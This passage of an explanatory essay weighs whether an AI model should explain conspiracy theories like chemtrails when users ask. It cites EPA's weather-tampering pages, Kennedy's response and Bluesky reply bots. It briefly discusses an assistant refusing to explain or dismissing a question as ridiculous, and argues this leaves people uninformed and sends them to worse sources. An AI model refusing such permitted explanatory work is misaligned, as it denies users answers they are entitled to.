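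The American government's experience gives this some support. When EPA published its pages, its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the agency was meeting people's concerns "head on" instead of dismissing them, according to E&E News' *Zeldin confronts furor over weather tampering, vows 'total transparency'*. Kennedy welcomed the announcement, although the pages contradict what he suggested, as NOTUS reported. Fourteen months later, Kennedy was promising an investigation. We can't tell whether the pages encouraged anyone's belief, but they did not end the argument.

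The objection is stronger against broadcasters than against an assistant in a private conversation. A news programme may introduce the theory to millions of people who had never heard of it, whereas the user has already heard of it and wants to know if it is true. A careful answer also need not be balanced or treat the theory as a serious possibility. The sample answer on chemtrails begins with "No" and spends most of its length on the reasons.

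Refusing to explain can also send people to worse sources, as FitzGerald and colleagues warned. If someone has seen a frightening number in a laboratory report and the assistant says only that the idea is ridiculous, they still don't know what the number means.

The objection is stronger when an answer reaches people who did not ask. Rand told the Journal that his team has built chatbots that reply to posts on the social network Bluesky, where anyone reading the comments can see the replies. Such a reply may correct some readers but introduce others to a rumour they would otherwise have missed. It may be better not to reply to a post that hardly anyone has seen, but if a post has spread widely, a short correction that begins with the facts will probably do more good than harm.
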